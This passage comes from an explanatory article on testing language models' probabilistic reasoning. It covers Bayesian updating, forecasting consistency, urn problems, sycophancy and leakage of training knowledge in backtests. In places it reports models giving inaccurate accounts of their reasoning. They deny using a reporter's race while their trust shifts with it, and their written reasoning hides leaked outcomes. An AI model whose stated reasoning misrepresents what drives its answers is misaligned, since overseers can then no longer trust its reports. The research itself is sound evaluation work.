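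Overall, the user's opinion changed Bayesian error only slightly, from a fall of 0.03 for Mistral 7B to a rise of 0.06 for the smallest Llama. The effect was clearer when Atwell and colleagues took the cases in which the opinion had raised the model's answer and split them by whether the neutral answer was above or below the implied posterior. The error rose by 0.03 to 0.21 in the cases that started above it and fell by 0.09 to 0.36 in those that started below.

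Sycophancy can reduce a model's Bayesian error by partly cancelling another fault. Model B gives a favourable report too little weight, answering 0.67 when its own likelihoods imply 0.80. If a user's agreement pushes the answer to 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05, although Model B still gives the report too little weight. Removing only the sycophancy would therefore increase the error.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, since raising an answer that is already too high must increase its error. The falls in error among answers that started too low are more informative, because those answers could have overshot the implied posterior and ended up further from it. The falls show that this didn't usually happen.

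### Logical checks for forecasters

Coherent probabilities must satisfy many relations besides Bayes' rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten of them in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, generated logically related versions, and asked a model for each probability separately.

Their arbitrage measure treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

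−2 log [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For p = 0.50 and q = 0.60, the profit is 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a violation. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the total is also ten points from 100%, but the profit is 0.057 because the measure penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

A second measure allows for noise. It assumes a forecaster that runs a limited number of simulations and reports how often the event occurs in them. Such estimates scatter most around 50%, so the measure divides the inconsistency by the scatter one would expect:

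|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 also score 0.14, the threshold. Paleka and colleagues assumed the amount of noise that this threshold permits and did not measure how much each forecaster's answers varied.

The table lists the ten relations. The last two columns give the correlation between the noise-tolerant measure and the Brier score across forecasters. Lower is better for both the measure and the Brier score, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

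| Relation | Requirement | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.24 | −0.31 |
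| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Bayes' rule follows from the conditional relation, because P(X) × P(E given X) and P(E) × P(X given E) must both equal P(X and E). The expected-evidence relation is the martingale property applied to the model's stated probabilities.

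The forecasters used models from 2024, and even the reasoning models were often inconsistent. By the arbitrage measure, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation relation on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites.

Averaged over all ten relations, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.85 for forecasting sites and 0.66 for news. Part of this is because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38). Consistency may therefore be related to forecasting in a way that general ability doesn't fully explain, although the number of forecasters was small.

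Results on the conditional checks correlated most reliably with accuracy, possibly because an uninformative forecaster can't easily pass them. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

### Current reasoning models

The best current models are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the expected-evidence relation, using facts that they had to infer. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives each source's track record. From this, the correct probability that a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance is

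0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the answer its other probabilities implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points (0.08 in log odds) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points (0.12) for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.37 in log odds for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

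To separate incoherence from scatter, Potash put some questions in three different wordings. If a model is coherent but unstable, its gaps vary around zero as the wording changes. The size of the persistent gap is the square root of

average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − (variance between wordings)/3.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of its gap. Averaging would not remove Gemini's persistent gap, which was 0.28.

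Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and had a gap of 0.15. Even within a single question, wordings that led a model to reason longer didn't produce smaller gaps.

Filbry and colleagues found that some reasoning does help in Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The experimenters use the model's own likelihoods to calculate the probabilities it should state after each answer. Without reasoning, the stated probabilities drifted away from the calculated ones after a few questions. Turning reasoning on greatly reduced the difference for all three models that had the option, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

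### Finding the faulty number

An incoherent set of answers contains at least one faulty number, but it need not be the posterior. Potash could look for the faulty number because the correct probabilities were known. When Gemini's direct and implied answers differed by more than 0.5 in log odds, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure was only 28%, so the fault was more often in the probabilities used to calculate the implied answer.

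One of DeepSeek's errors was easier to locate. The model had a table of 300 batteries and had to estimate how many would keep their capacity if technicians charged them all slowly. It answered 67%, which was the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Those came mostly from an older production line, whose batteries did better under slow charging. DeepSeek correctly stated each line's share of the batteries and the success rates, which together imply 60.5%. Like Model B, it had all the information it needed but combined it incorrectly.

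This check is especially unreliable when stated likelihoods are near zero. In 99% to 100% of Vitali and Banaji's trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a probability of exactly 0% that a nurse performs surgery. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and the implied posterior is 100% whatever the prior was. Smaller errors can also make a correct answer look like under-updating. If evidence has an 8% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is true and a 2% chance when it is false, a prior of 0.50 should become 0.80. If the model states 1% instead of 2%, the implied posterior is 0.89, so the correct answer of 0.80 appears too low.

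The form of the question can affect the measured error as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o mini's Bayesian error rose from 0.20 to 0.42 when Atwell and colleagues asked how many times out of ten it would call an outcome true, instead of asking for a probability. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for several candidate answers to problems with a known correct posterior. Asking for a weight with each candidate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, while using those weights to average the candidates changed it by only 0.05 points. A departure from Bayes' rule that appears with only one form of question is therefore weak evidence of faulty updating.

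### Coherence without accuracy

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model in Potash's test, with an average gap of 0.08 between its direct and implied answers. But its direct answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.34. Across all seven models, the average error was 0.09 when the prompt stated every probability and 0.69 when it used words such as "usually". The models often interpreted these words as different numbers from those Potash used to create the items. This resembles Model C's mistaken assumption about the report, except that "usually" has no single correct value.

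Incoherence is still a useful warning of error. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two unequal answers to the same question can't both be right. But answers that agree may share the same error.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration left these violations unchanged. When Atwell and colleagues corrected only the models' priors to match actual outcomes, the models became less coherent because their stated posteriors no longer fitted the new priors. Adjusting the posterior odds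 in the same proportion as the prior odds reduced the Bayesian error.

Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can truthfully report the beliefs it acts on even if those beliefs break the rules of probability. A model's incoherent probabilities may therefore still predict what it will do.

Making a forecaster more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other relations nor their accuracy reliably improved. Training a model to be coherent carries a similar risk. Model B could become coherent by raising its posterior to 0.80, which would correct its error. It could also keep its answer of 0.67 and lower its estimate of the report's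 reliability to two thirds, which would turn it into Model C.

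## Giving the model all the information it needs

The tests so far leave some doubt about what information a model had when it answered. A tester can remove much of that doubt by putting every relevant fact in the prompt and choosing a question whose correct answer follows from those facts. Any remaining systematic error can't come from missing information. With the true report and its reliability in the prompt, Models A and C should answer 0.80, while Model B still answers 0.67.

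But the remaining error can have causes other than faulty updating. Model D would give the same answer if it discounted the stated reliability, and another model might misread a long prompt. A prompt can also state every number in a puzzle about urns, but it can't include everything relevant to a question about next month's news.

### Grether's regression

In a typical urn problem, one urn holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and another holds two red and eight blue. The prompt gives the probability of drawing from each urn and the colour of the ball drawn, and the model has to work out the probability that the ball came from the first urn. The probabilities of drawing from each urn are the prior, and the urns' contents determine the likelihoods, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

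Economists often analyse the answers with a model that David Grether published in 1980. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes it as a generalised Bayes' rule with one weight for the evidence and another for the prior. In log odds, it becomes a regression:

posterior log odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × prior log odds + scatter.

Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. The model reacts too little to evidence if α is below 1 and too much if α is above 1. It gives the prior too little weight if β is below 1, which is called base-rate neglect, and too much if β is above 1.

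Suppose Model B is given the 80% reliable report, with a prior of 0.2 in some cases and 0.8 in others. When the prior is 0.2, its posterior is 0.33 after a favourable report and 0.11 after an unfavourable one, a difference of 1.39 in log odds. The log likelihood ratios of the two reports are 1.39 and −1.39, which differ by 2.77, so α is 1.39/2.77, or 0.5. After a favourable report, the posteriors from the two priors are 0.33 and 0.89. They differ by 2.77 in log odds, as much as the priors do, so β is 1. Model B therefore underweights the evidence but uses its prior correctly. A tester who used only priors of 0.5 couldn't estimate β, because the log odds of 0.5 are zero.

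Errors in the measured prior lower the estimate of β, which can look like base-rate neglect. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, people looked at a grid and reported their own priors, so the analysis had to account for such errors. It used the true prior as an instrument, estimating β only from the part of the reported prior that the true prior predicts. With a language model, the tester can avoid the problem by stating the prior in the prompt.

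For people, α depends on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people problems with a prior of 0.5 and 16 strengths of evidence. People overreacted to evidence with a reliability below about 64% and underreacted to stronger evidence. On average, they treated a log likelihood ratio of S as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table converts this curve into values of α and adds two of the models from the running example.

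| Stated reliability of the report | α for people | α for Model B | α for Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 55% | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Models B and D look the same at 80%, but Model D's weight falls as the stated reliability rises. Varying the strength of the evidence can therefore separate faulty updating from doubt. Doubt can't explain the human weights above 1, because it only makes evidence count for less. The table also shows how a narrow choice of problems can mislead. Augenblick and colleagues point to a survey that concluded that people mostly underreact, but none of the more than 500 experimental treatments it covered used a reliability below 60%.

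An analysis with only two weights, one for the prior and one for the evidence, may also mistake other biases for overweighting. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, asked people to judge the share of red balls in an urn from sequences of draws. With only those two weights, the group seemed to overweight the evidence and neglect the prior. Once the analysis also allowed for other biases, such as reading too much into streaks, the overweighting disappeared but the neglect of the prior remained. A tester who shows a language model several reports in a row should therefore vary their order.

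### Urn and base-rate problems for language models

*CogBench* (2024), an early set of psychology experiments for language models, includes an urn problem in which a wheel of fortune selects the urn. In the sample prompt, six of the wheel's ten sections lead to urn F, which holds eight red balls and two blue, and the ball drawn is red. The correct probability that it came from urn F is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 0.86. The prompt ends with the reply already begun, up to the decimal point, so the model has to complete the number without working it out first. Current models can usually calculate before answering, and those Potash tested came close to the correct answers when the prompt stated every probability.

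A model may do well on a well-known puzzle because it remembers the answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* asked each model ten questions about beliefs, including one on base rates, 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. The questions came from published psychology experiments, so the models may have seen both the questions and the answers in training. Changing the numbers stops a model from recalling an answer, but it can still recognise the type of problem and apply the formula. The same model can then neglect a base rate that appears somewhere less obvious.

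The formula is less obvious in poker. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's cards with exact Bayesian answers. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. The Bayesian answers took the opponent's strategy into account, so if the model didn't know that strategy, some of the weak correlation could come from missing information. The error on trash hands is harder to explain that way, because anyone who knows the deck can work out how common bad hands are.

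Grether's regression would describe these updates badly, because the scatter around the line matters as much as the slope. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the figures carried over to log odds, α would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which would look like underreaction even though the model's updates are far too large.

The September 2026 base-rate study by Vitali and Banaji shows why the tester should set the priors and likelihoods. In that study, the models supplied their own for a puzzle about a doctor and a nurse. Before any evidence, GPT-4o put the probability that the man was the doctor at about 73%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put it at about 67%. Both then moved close to the Bayesian answer, but that answer was 100% whatever the prior, because the models had assigned zero probability to a nurse performing surgery. The study therefore can't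 show whether the models weight base rates correctly, and a regression in log odds can't include such cases.

Vitali and Banaji also report that both models condemned a person who used base rates the way the models had. This person was told that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and judged the man more likely to be a doctor. Claude gave the judgement the lowest possible fairness score every time. The condemnation fits the models' own likelihoods, though Vitali and Banaji call it hypocrisy. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and it was wrong to rate the man higher.

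A model may also discard a piece of evidence before any updating begins. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, told models from OpenAI and Anthropic the contents of two urns and passed on another participant's report of a ball's colour. The report was true 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't state this. The model had to estimate the reporter's reliability, q, and then combine the evidence. If a share p of the first urn's balls are red and the same share of the second urn's are blue, a report of red has the likelihood ratio

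[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)].

When p and q are both 0.8, the ratio is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. When q is 0.5, the ratio is 1, so the report has no effect.

Models set q to 0.5 in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the reporter, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black one. They often said they weren't using the participant's race. When they did assess reporters, they trusted those described as Black slightly more. In Grether's regression, this pattern could look like Model B's fault, because a model that gives a report full weight in half its sessions and none in the rest has an average α of 0.5. The tester therefore has to look at individual answers as well as the average.

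A model can reasonably have low trust in an unknown reporter, but its trust shouldn't depend on whether the reporter is described as Black or white, because Arnold and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random. In a longer version of the game, the model learned after each of 12 rounds whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black- and white-described reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Three of the five had begun by trusting nobody, so they had little gap for the feedback to close. Still, the models responded similarly to identical records, which suggests that the gap in single sessions came from an assumption about the reporter rather than a faulty way of combining evidence.

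### Forecasting a series of numbers

A tester who generates a series of numbers knows the best possible forecast of what comes next. *Behavioral Economics of AI* used series in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random shock:

x_t = ρ x_{t−1} + ε_t.

The parameter ρ measures persistence, and the best forecast s steps ahead is ρ^s times the latest value. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20 one step ahead and 0.5 five steps ahead. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 would forecast 30 and 3.9. Regressing a model's forecasts on the latest values recovers the ρ its forecasts imply.

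The researchers generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ, from 0 to 1. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and made five rounds of forecasts, seeing one new value after each round. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts of the next value that implied a ρ close to the true one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the paper classes as smaller models, overestimated ρ, as people do, most strongly when the true ρ was low. When forecasting five steps ahead, the larger models overestimated ρ too.

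However, only the researchers knew ρ. The models had to estimate it from 40 points on a chart, so their information was incomplete, and they could also misread the chart. A forecaster who has mostly seen persistent series would reasonably lean towards a high ρ when the data are unclear, and this would cause the largest overestimates when the true ρ is low.

Another version of the prompt gave the formula and the fact that ρ lay between 0 and 1, but not its value. The larger models' forecasts of the next value became more biased, whereas people's forecasts don't change with this information. Even a forecaster who used the information correctly could become more biased. If the true ρ is 0 and the forecaster knows that it can't be negative, every error in estimating ρ is an overestimate. After 40 values, and with no other reason to prefer one ρ over another, the average overestimate would be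 about 0.14. Only a larger bias would be evidence that a model had misused the information. A prompt that gave the value of ρ would be a cleaner test.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of real returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week, in 1,283 separate contests. Without names, the model couldn't recall how particular companies had performed. It gave most weight to the latest returns, as if recent winners would keep winning. Returns tend to reverse over such short periods, and the model's rankings were negatively related to the following week's returns.

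Twelve returns are too few to reveal that tendency. GPT-4o would have had to recall it from the finance research in its training text, so the error could come from failing to recall it or from wrongly assuming that trends continue. Of the prompts Chen and colleagues tried to correct the error, the most effective had the model first review the findings of a well-known paper on how investors extrapolate. That reduced the effect by only about 30%, which makes a simple recall failure less likely. GPT-4o also extrapolated when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow, and in simulated series where high values tended to precede low ones.

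In another of their experiments, GPT-4o received ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 cases. Its average forecast for the following month was 2.0%, while the supplied returns averaged 1.38% and the actual result was 1.12%. It also gave a range that should have contained the result 80% of the time but did so only 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the supplied data would have contained it 78% of the time. Missing information can't explain this gap, because the model could have found the better range with a short calculation. A mistaken assumption may explain part of the optimism. The model avoided negative forecasts, and Chen and colleagues suggest it had learned that expected returns shouldn't be negative.

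### Questions with the answer in the prompt

Factual questions are a simpler way to test whether a model uses what it reads. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

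The test sorts a model's errors by whether the passage was sufficient. Missing information may explain an error if the passage was insufficient, but usually doesn't if it was sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the rater, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Given sufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most questions correctly. When the passages were insufficient, they often answered incorrectly instead of declining.

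A model may have the information it needs even when the passage is insufficient. The models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by guessing between two options but mostly, Joren and colleagues believe, because they had already learned the answer. A model can also use a sufficient passage correctly and still be marked wrong, because some passages contradicted the answer key. Other errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts from different sentences, and for many the researchers couldn't determine the cause.

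The rater also makes mistakes. About 65 of every 1,000 passages it labels sufficient are insufficient. If models fail on 38% to 65% of those, as they did on insufficient passages generally, they would make 25 to 42 errors on them. For a model that makes 100 errors on the 1,000 passages, missing information would then explain at least a quarter of the errors that look like misuse.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports that very small models use passages much less effectively. In the main test, four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters were given passages guaranteed to contain the answer. They still failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they couldn't answer unaided. Adding the passage also made the 7-billion-parameter model fail on 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

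Some of those failures may be due to the passages or the scoring rather than the models. Pandey selected passages by searching for the answer's wording, so a passage could mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. Such a passage contains the answer but isn't sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense. The scoring also required an exact match, and counting longer or partly matching answers would raise the largest model's success rate on the questions it couldn't answer unaided from 15% to about 21%. Still, the most common failure was an answer with no meaningful connection to the passage, which suggests that these models barely used it. The result is weak evidence about current frontier models, which are far larger.

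### News, with a human crowd as the standard

Nobody can calculate how much a news story should change a real forecast. EvolveCast, the framework in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, therefore compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast. It matches 203 Metaculus questions with news to make 1,613 pairs. The model makes a forecast, sees a headline and short excerpt, and forecasts again. Scoring the model against the final outcome would penalise it for sensibly saying 60% when that was all the evidence supported.

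The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and their forecasts generally changed less than the crowd's. When the researchers classified each change as up, down or unchanged, the best model matched the crowd in 35% of cases. Agreement was higher when they asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, rising from 34% to 49% for one model. The paper concludes that the models estimate the direction of news better than its strength.

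*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also supports the finding about direction. It used everyday inferences that human annotators had labeled only by whether a new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely. All 15 model configurations shifted their probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The labels don't include correct probabilities, so they can't show whether those shifts were too large or too small.

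EvolveCast does judge the size of updates, but its comparison between the models and the crowd is uneven. The crowd could read everything published between the two forecasts, while the model got one headline. If five stories together raised the crowd's forecast by ten points, a model that moved two points after seeing one of the headlines might have updated by the right amount. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of less than about ten points. Both limitations make models look too cautious.

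The crowd may also move too little, because the average forecast of a group can underreact even when every member updates correctly, as the regression of errors on revisions showed. A model that combined everyone's information properly would then move further than the crowd and get a lower score for it.

### Evidence for and against a view

A supplied fact can conflict with something the model learned in training. If a prompt states that a certain penguin can fly, a model that says it can't may be relying on its knowledge of penguins. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this problem by using made-up words such as "Kitylu", so the model can rely only on the prompt. Each conversation gives general rules, asks whether a conclusion holds, and then adds facts one at a time. Some facts support the conclusion, and others create an exception that defeats it. A program works out the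 correct answer after each new fact.

Most of the nine models responded correctly to supporting facts more often than to exceptions. In the conversations about general rules, when GPT-5.1, running without extended reasoning, had answered Yes, its next answer was correct about 97% of the time if the new fact supported that Yes, but only 3.5% of the time if the new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer correctly in only 20% of those cases. Like Model B, it seemed to identify the effect of the evidence but often failed to update its answer.

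Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their main comparison doesn't establish that. In both conditions, the model first answers Yes. The correct answer stays Yes after supporting evidence and changes to No after a defeating fact. A model that always answers Yes would therefore score 100% in the first condition and 0% in the second, without being attached to its earlier answer. Testing cases where the model first answered No and new evidence made Yes correct would separate the two explanations. GPT-5-mini might also have treated the rules as tendencies, in which case it could call a conclusion weaker but still more likely true than false without contradicting itself.

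Extended reasoning reduced the gap between the two conditions from 67 percentage points to about one for Qwen3-32B. The order of the questions also mattered. One Gemma model showed no gap when it gave its answer before labelling the effect of the new fact, but a 26-point gap when it labelled the effect first. Missing information can't explain that change, because the evidence was the same in both orders.

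### Reading the evidence and weighing it

Adding evidence to a prompt gives the model more complete information but also more to read. When EvolveCast supplied every earlier headline along with the latest one, agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for one model and from 34% to 30% for another. The models may have given old news too much weight or lost track of which story was newest.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a task that can separate reading from updating. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and all values are equally likely at first. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

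(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The prompt gives the earlier tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a count of each. Both contain the same evidence about the next toss, so a model should give the same answer in both cases. If it answers correctly from the counts but not from the full record, the error is in reading or counting.

The formula also shows why equal beliefs don't always call for equal updates. Six heads in 8 tosses and 45 heads in 64 both give a probability of about 0.70. One more head should raise the first estimate to 0.73 but leave the second at about 0.70, because the second rests on much more evidence. Similarly, if years of reports in a forecasting model's training text support its initial estimate, it may be right to change that estimate very little after one headline. A tester who knows only the estimate and the headline can't tell whether such a small change is correct.

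## Taking information away from the model

Putting every relevant fact in a prompt doesn't remove what a model learned in training. This matters for questions about real events. Testers rarely want to wait months for an outcome, so they usually run a backtest, in which the model forecasts a past event from evidence that existed beforehand. If the training text reported the outcome, a good forecast may come from memory, a problem researchers call leakage.

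### How a leaked outcome distorts the tests

Even a partial memory does damage. In the model that Zhang and Stadie (2026) set out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, leakage pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

Every error shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, so the Brier score shrinks to (1 − w)² times its original value. The score falls by 75% when w = 0.5 and by 51% when w = 0.3.

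The coefficients in regressions of errors also shrink. With w = 0.5, Model B's coefficient on the report drops from 0.27 to about 0.13 and its Brier score drops from 0.18 to 0.04, although Model B still gives the report half the weight it should.

Leakage can also make a sound model look faulty. A model that uses the 80% reliable report perfectly should answer 0.80 or 0.20. With w = 0.5, its answer after a favourable report is 0.90 if the event happens and 0.40 if it doesn't. After an unfavourable report, the answers are 0.60 and 0.10. The events it rates above 0.5 are exactly the events that happen, so it looks badly underconfident. In tests of belief changes, a model that remembers the outcome starts close to the right answer and barely moves when it reads the evidence, which a tester could mistake for underreaction.

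Invented cases such as urn problems avoid all this, because no training text reports their outcomes. For real events, testers have four main methods.

| Method | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore everything after a date | What the prompt permits | Whether the model can comply |
| Hide names, dates and figures | Cues that identify the case | Whether the model recognises the case anyway, and what evidence it has lost |
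| Use only events after training ended | Knowledge of the outcome | How quickly the model's other knowledge goes out of date |
| Train a model on text up to a date | Everything the model has learned | Whether stronger models reason the same way |

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest method is to instruct the model to ignore what it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so any of the models could have been trained on the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have been.

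Li and colleagues used four versions of the prompt. Each asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. All the questions resolved after that date. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast the older questions no better than the newer ones.

They forecast them much better. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to ignore.

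The three models trained specifically for reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064 for direct answers, and 0.097 against 0.067 with step-by-step reasoning). 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no detectable reference to forbidden facts, so reading it would rarely have exposed the leak. The larger gaps don't establish that reasoning training makes leakage worse, because these three models may have memorised more outcomes.

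People found the newer questions about as difficult as the older ones. Early forecasts by the Metaculus community scored 0.243 on the newer questions and 0.232 on the older ones. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. These resolved after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek's, which fell around the end of that year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it wasn't the better forecaster in general.

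We can't tell from the comparison whether DeepSeek remembered the outcomes or only knew more about the weeks before them. Either would break the instruction to ignore everything since January 2023, but DeepSeek would still have had to reason its way to a forecast if it knew only the background.

Instructing a model to ignore a fact works better when the fact is the answer itself than when it only affects the answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that models told to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff changed their answers as intended on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer. On a question of the second kind, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

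Reasoning models did much better on this second type, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model that knows about the delay can still work out that someone in 2018 would have said 2020. Working out how uncertain a well-informed person would have been about an election is much harder when you know who won.

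Better prompts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions like the Olympics one, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25.1%. Another test asked Llama 3.3 whether historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff set no later than the year of the event. Even with the better prompt, the model revealed knowledge from after the cutoff about one time in ten.

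### Remembering what was public

A model that tries to follow a cutoff can also break it, because following it requires knowing what was public on that date. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested this knowledge in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate but 1.07 points for quarterly GDP growth.

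Statistical agencies revise GDP figures after first publishing them. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first published figure, its answers behaved like a mixture with about two thirds of the weight on that figure and one third on the revised one, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

Crane and colleagues then told the model not to use data from later quarters and checked whether its errors were correlated with the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus the professional forecast. A simple regression showed no relationship. After they controlled for current, past and expected growth, a one-point surprise was associated with a recalled figure about 0.16 points higher in data since 1990, excluding 2020. They call the evidence preliminary. It depends on the professional forecasts being close to efficient, but average forecasts often underreact to news.

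The model also misjudged when figures came out. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest available month of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one series cited a figure that was still unpublished. The model also cited old figures after new ones had appeared. A prompt telling it to be less cautious reduced this second error for consumer prices but made it cite unpublished figures more often. These errors look more like imperfect recall of release dates than a refusal to follow instructions.

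### Changing only the date

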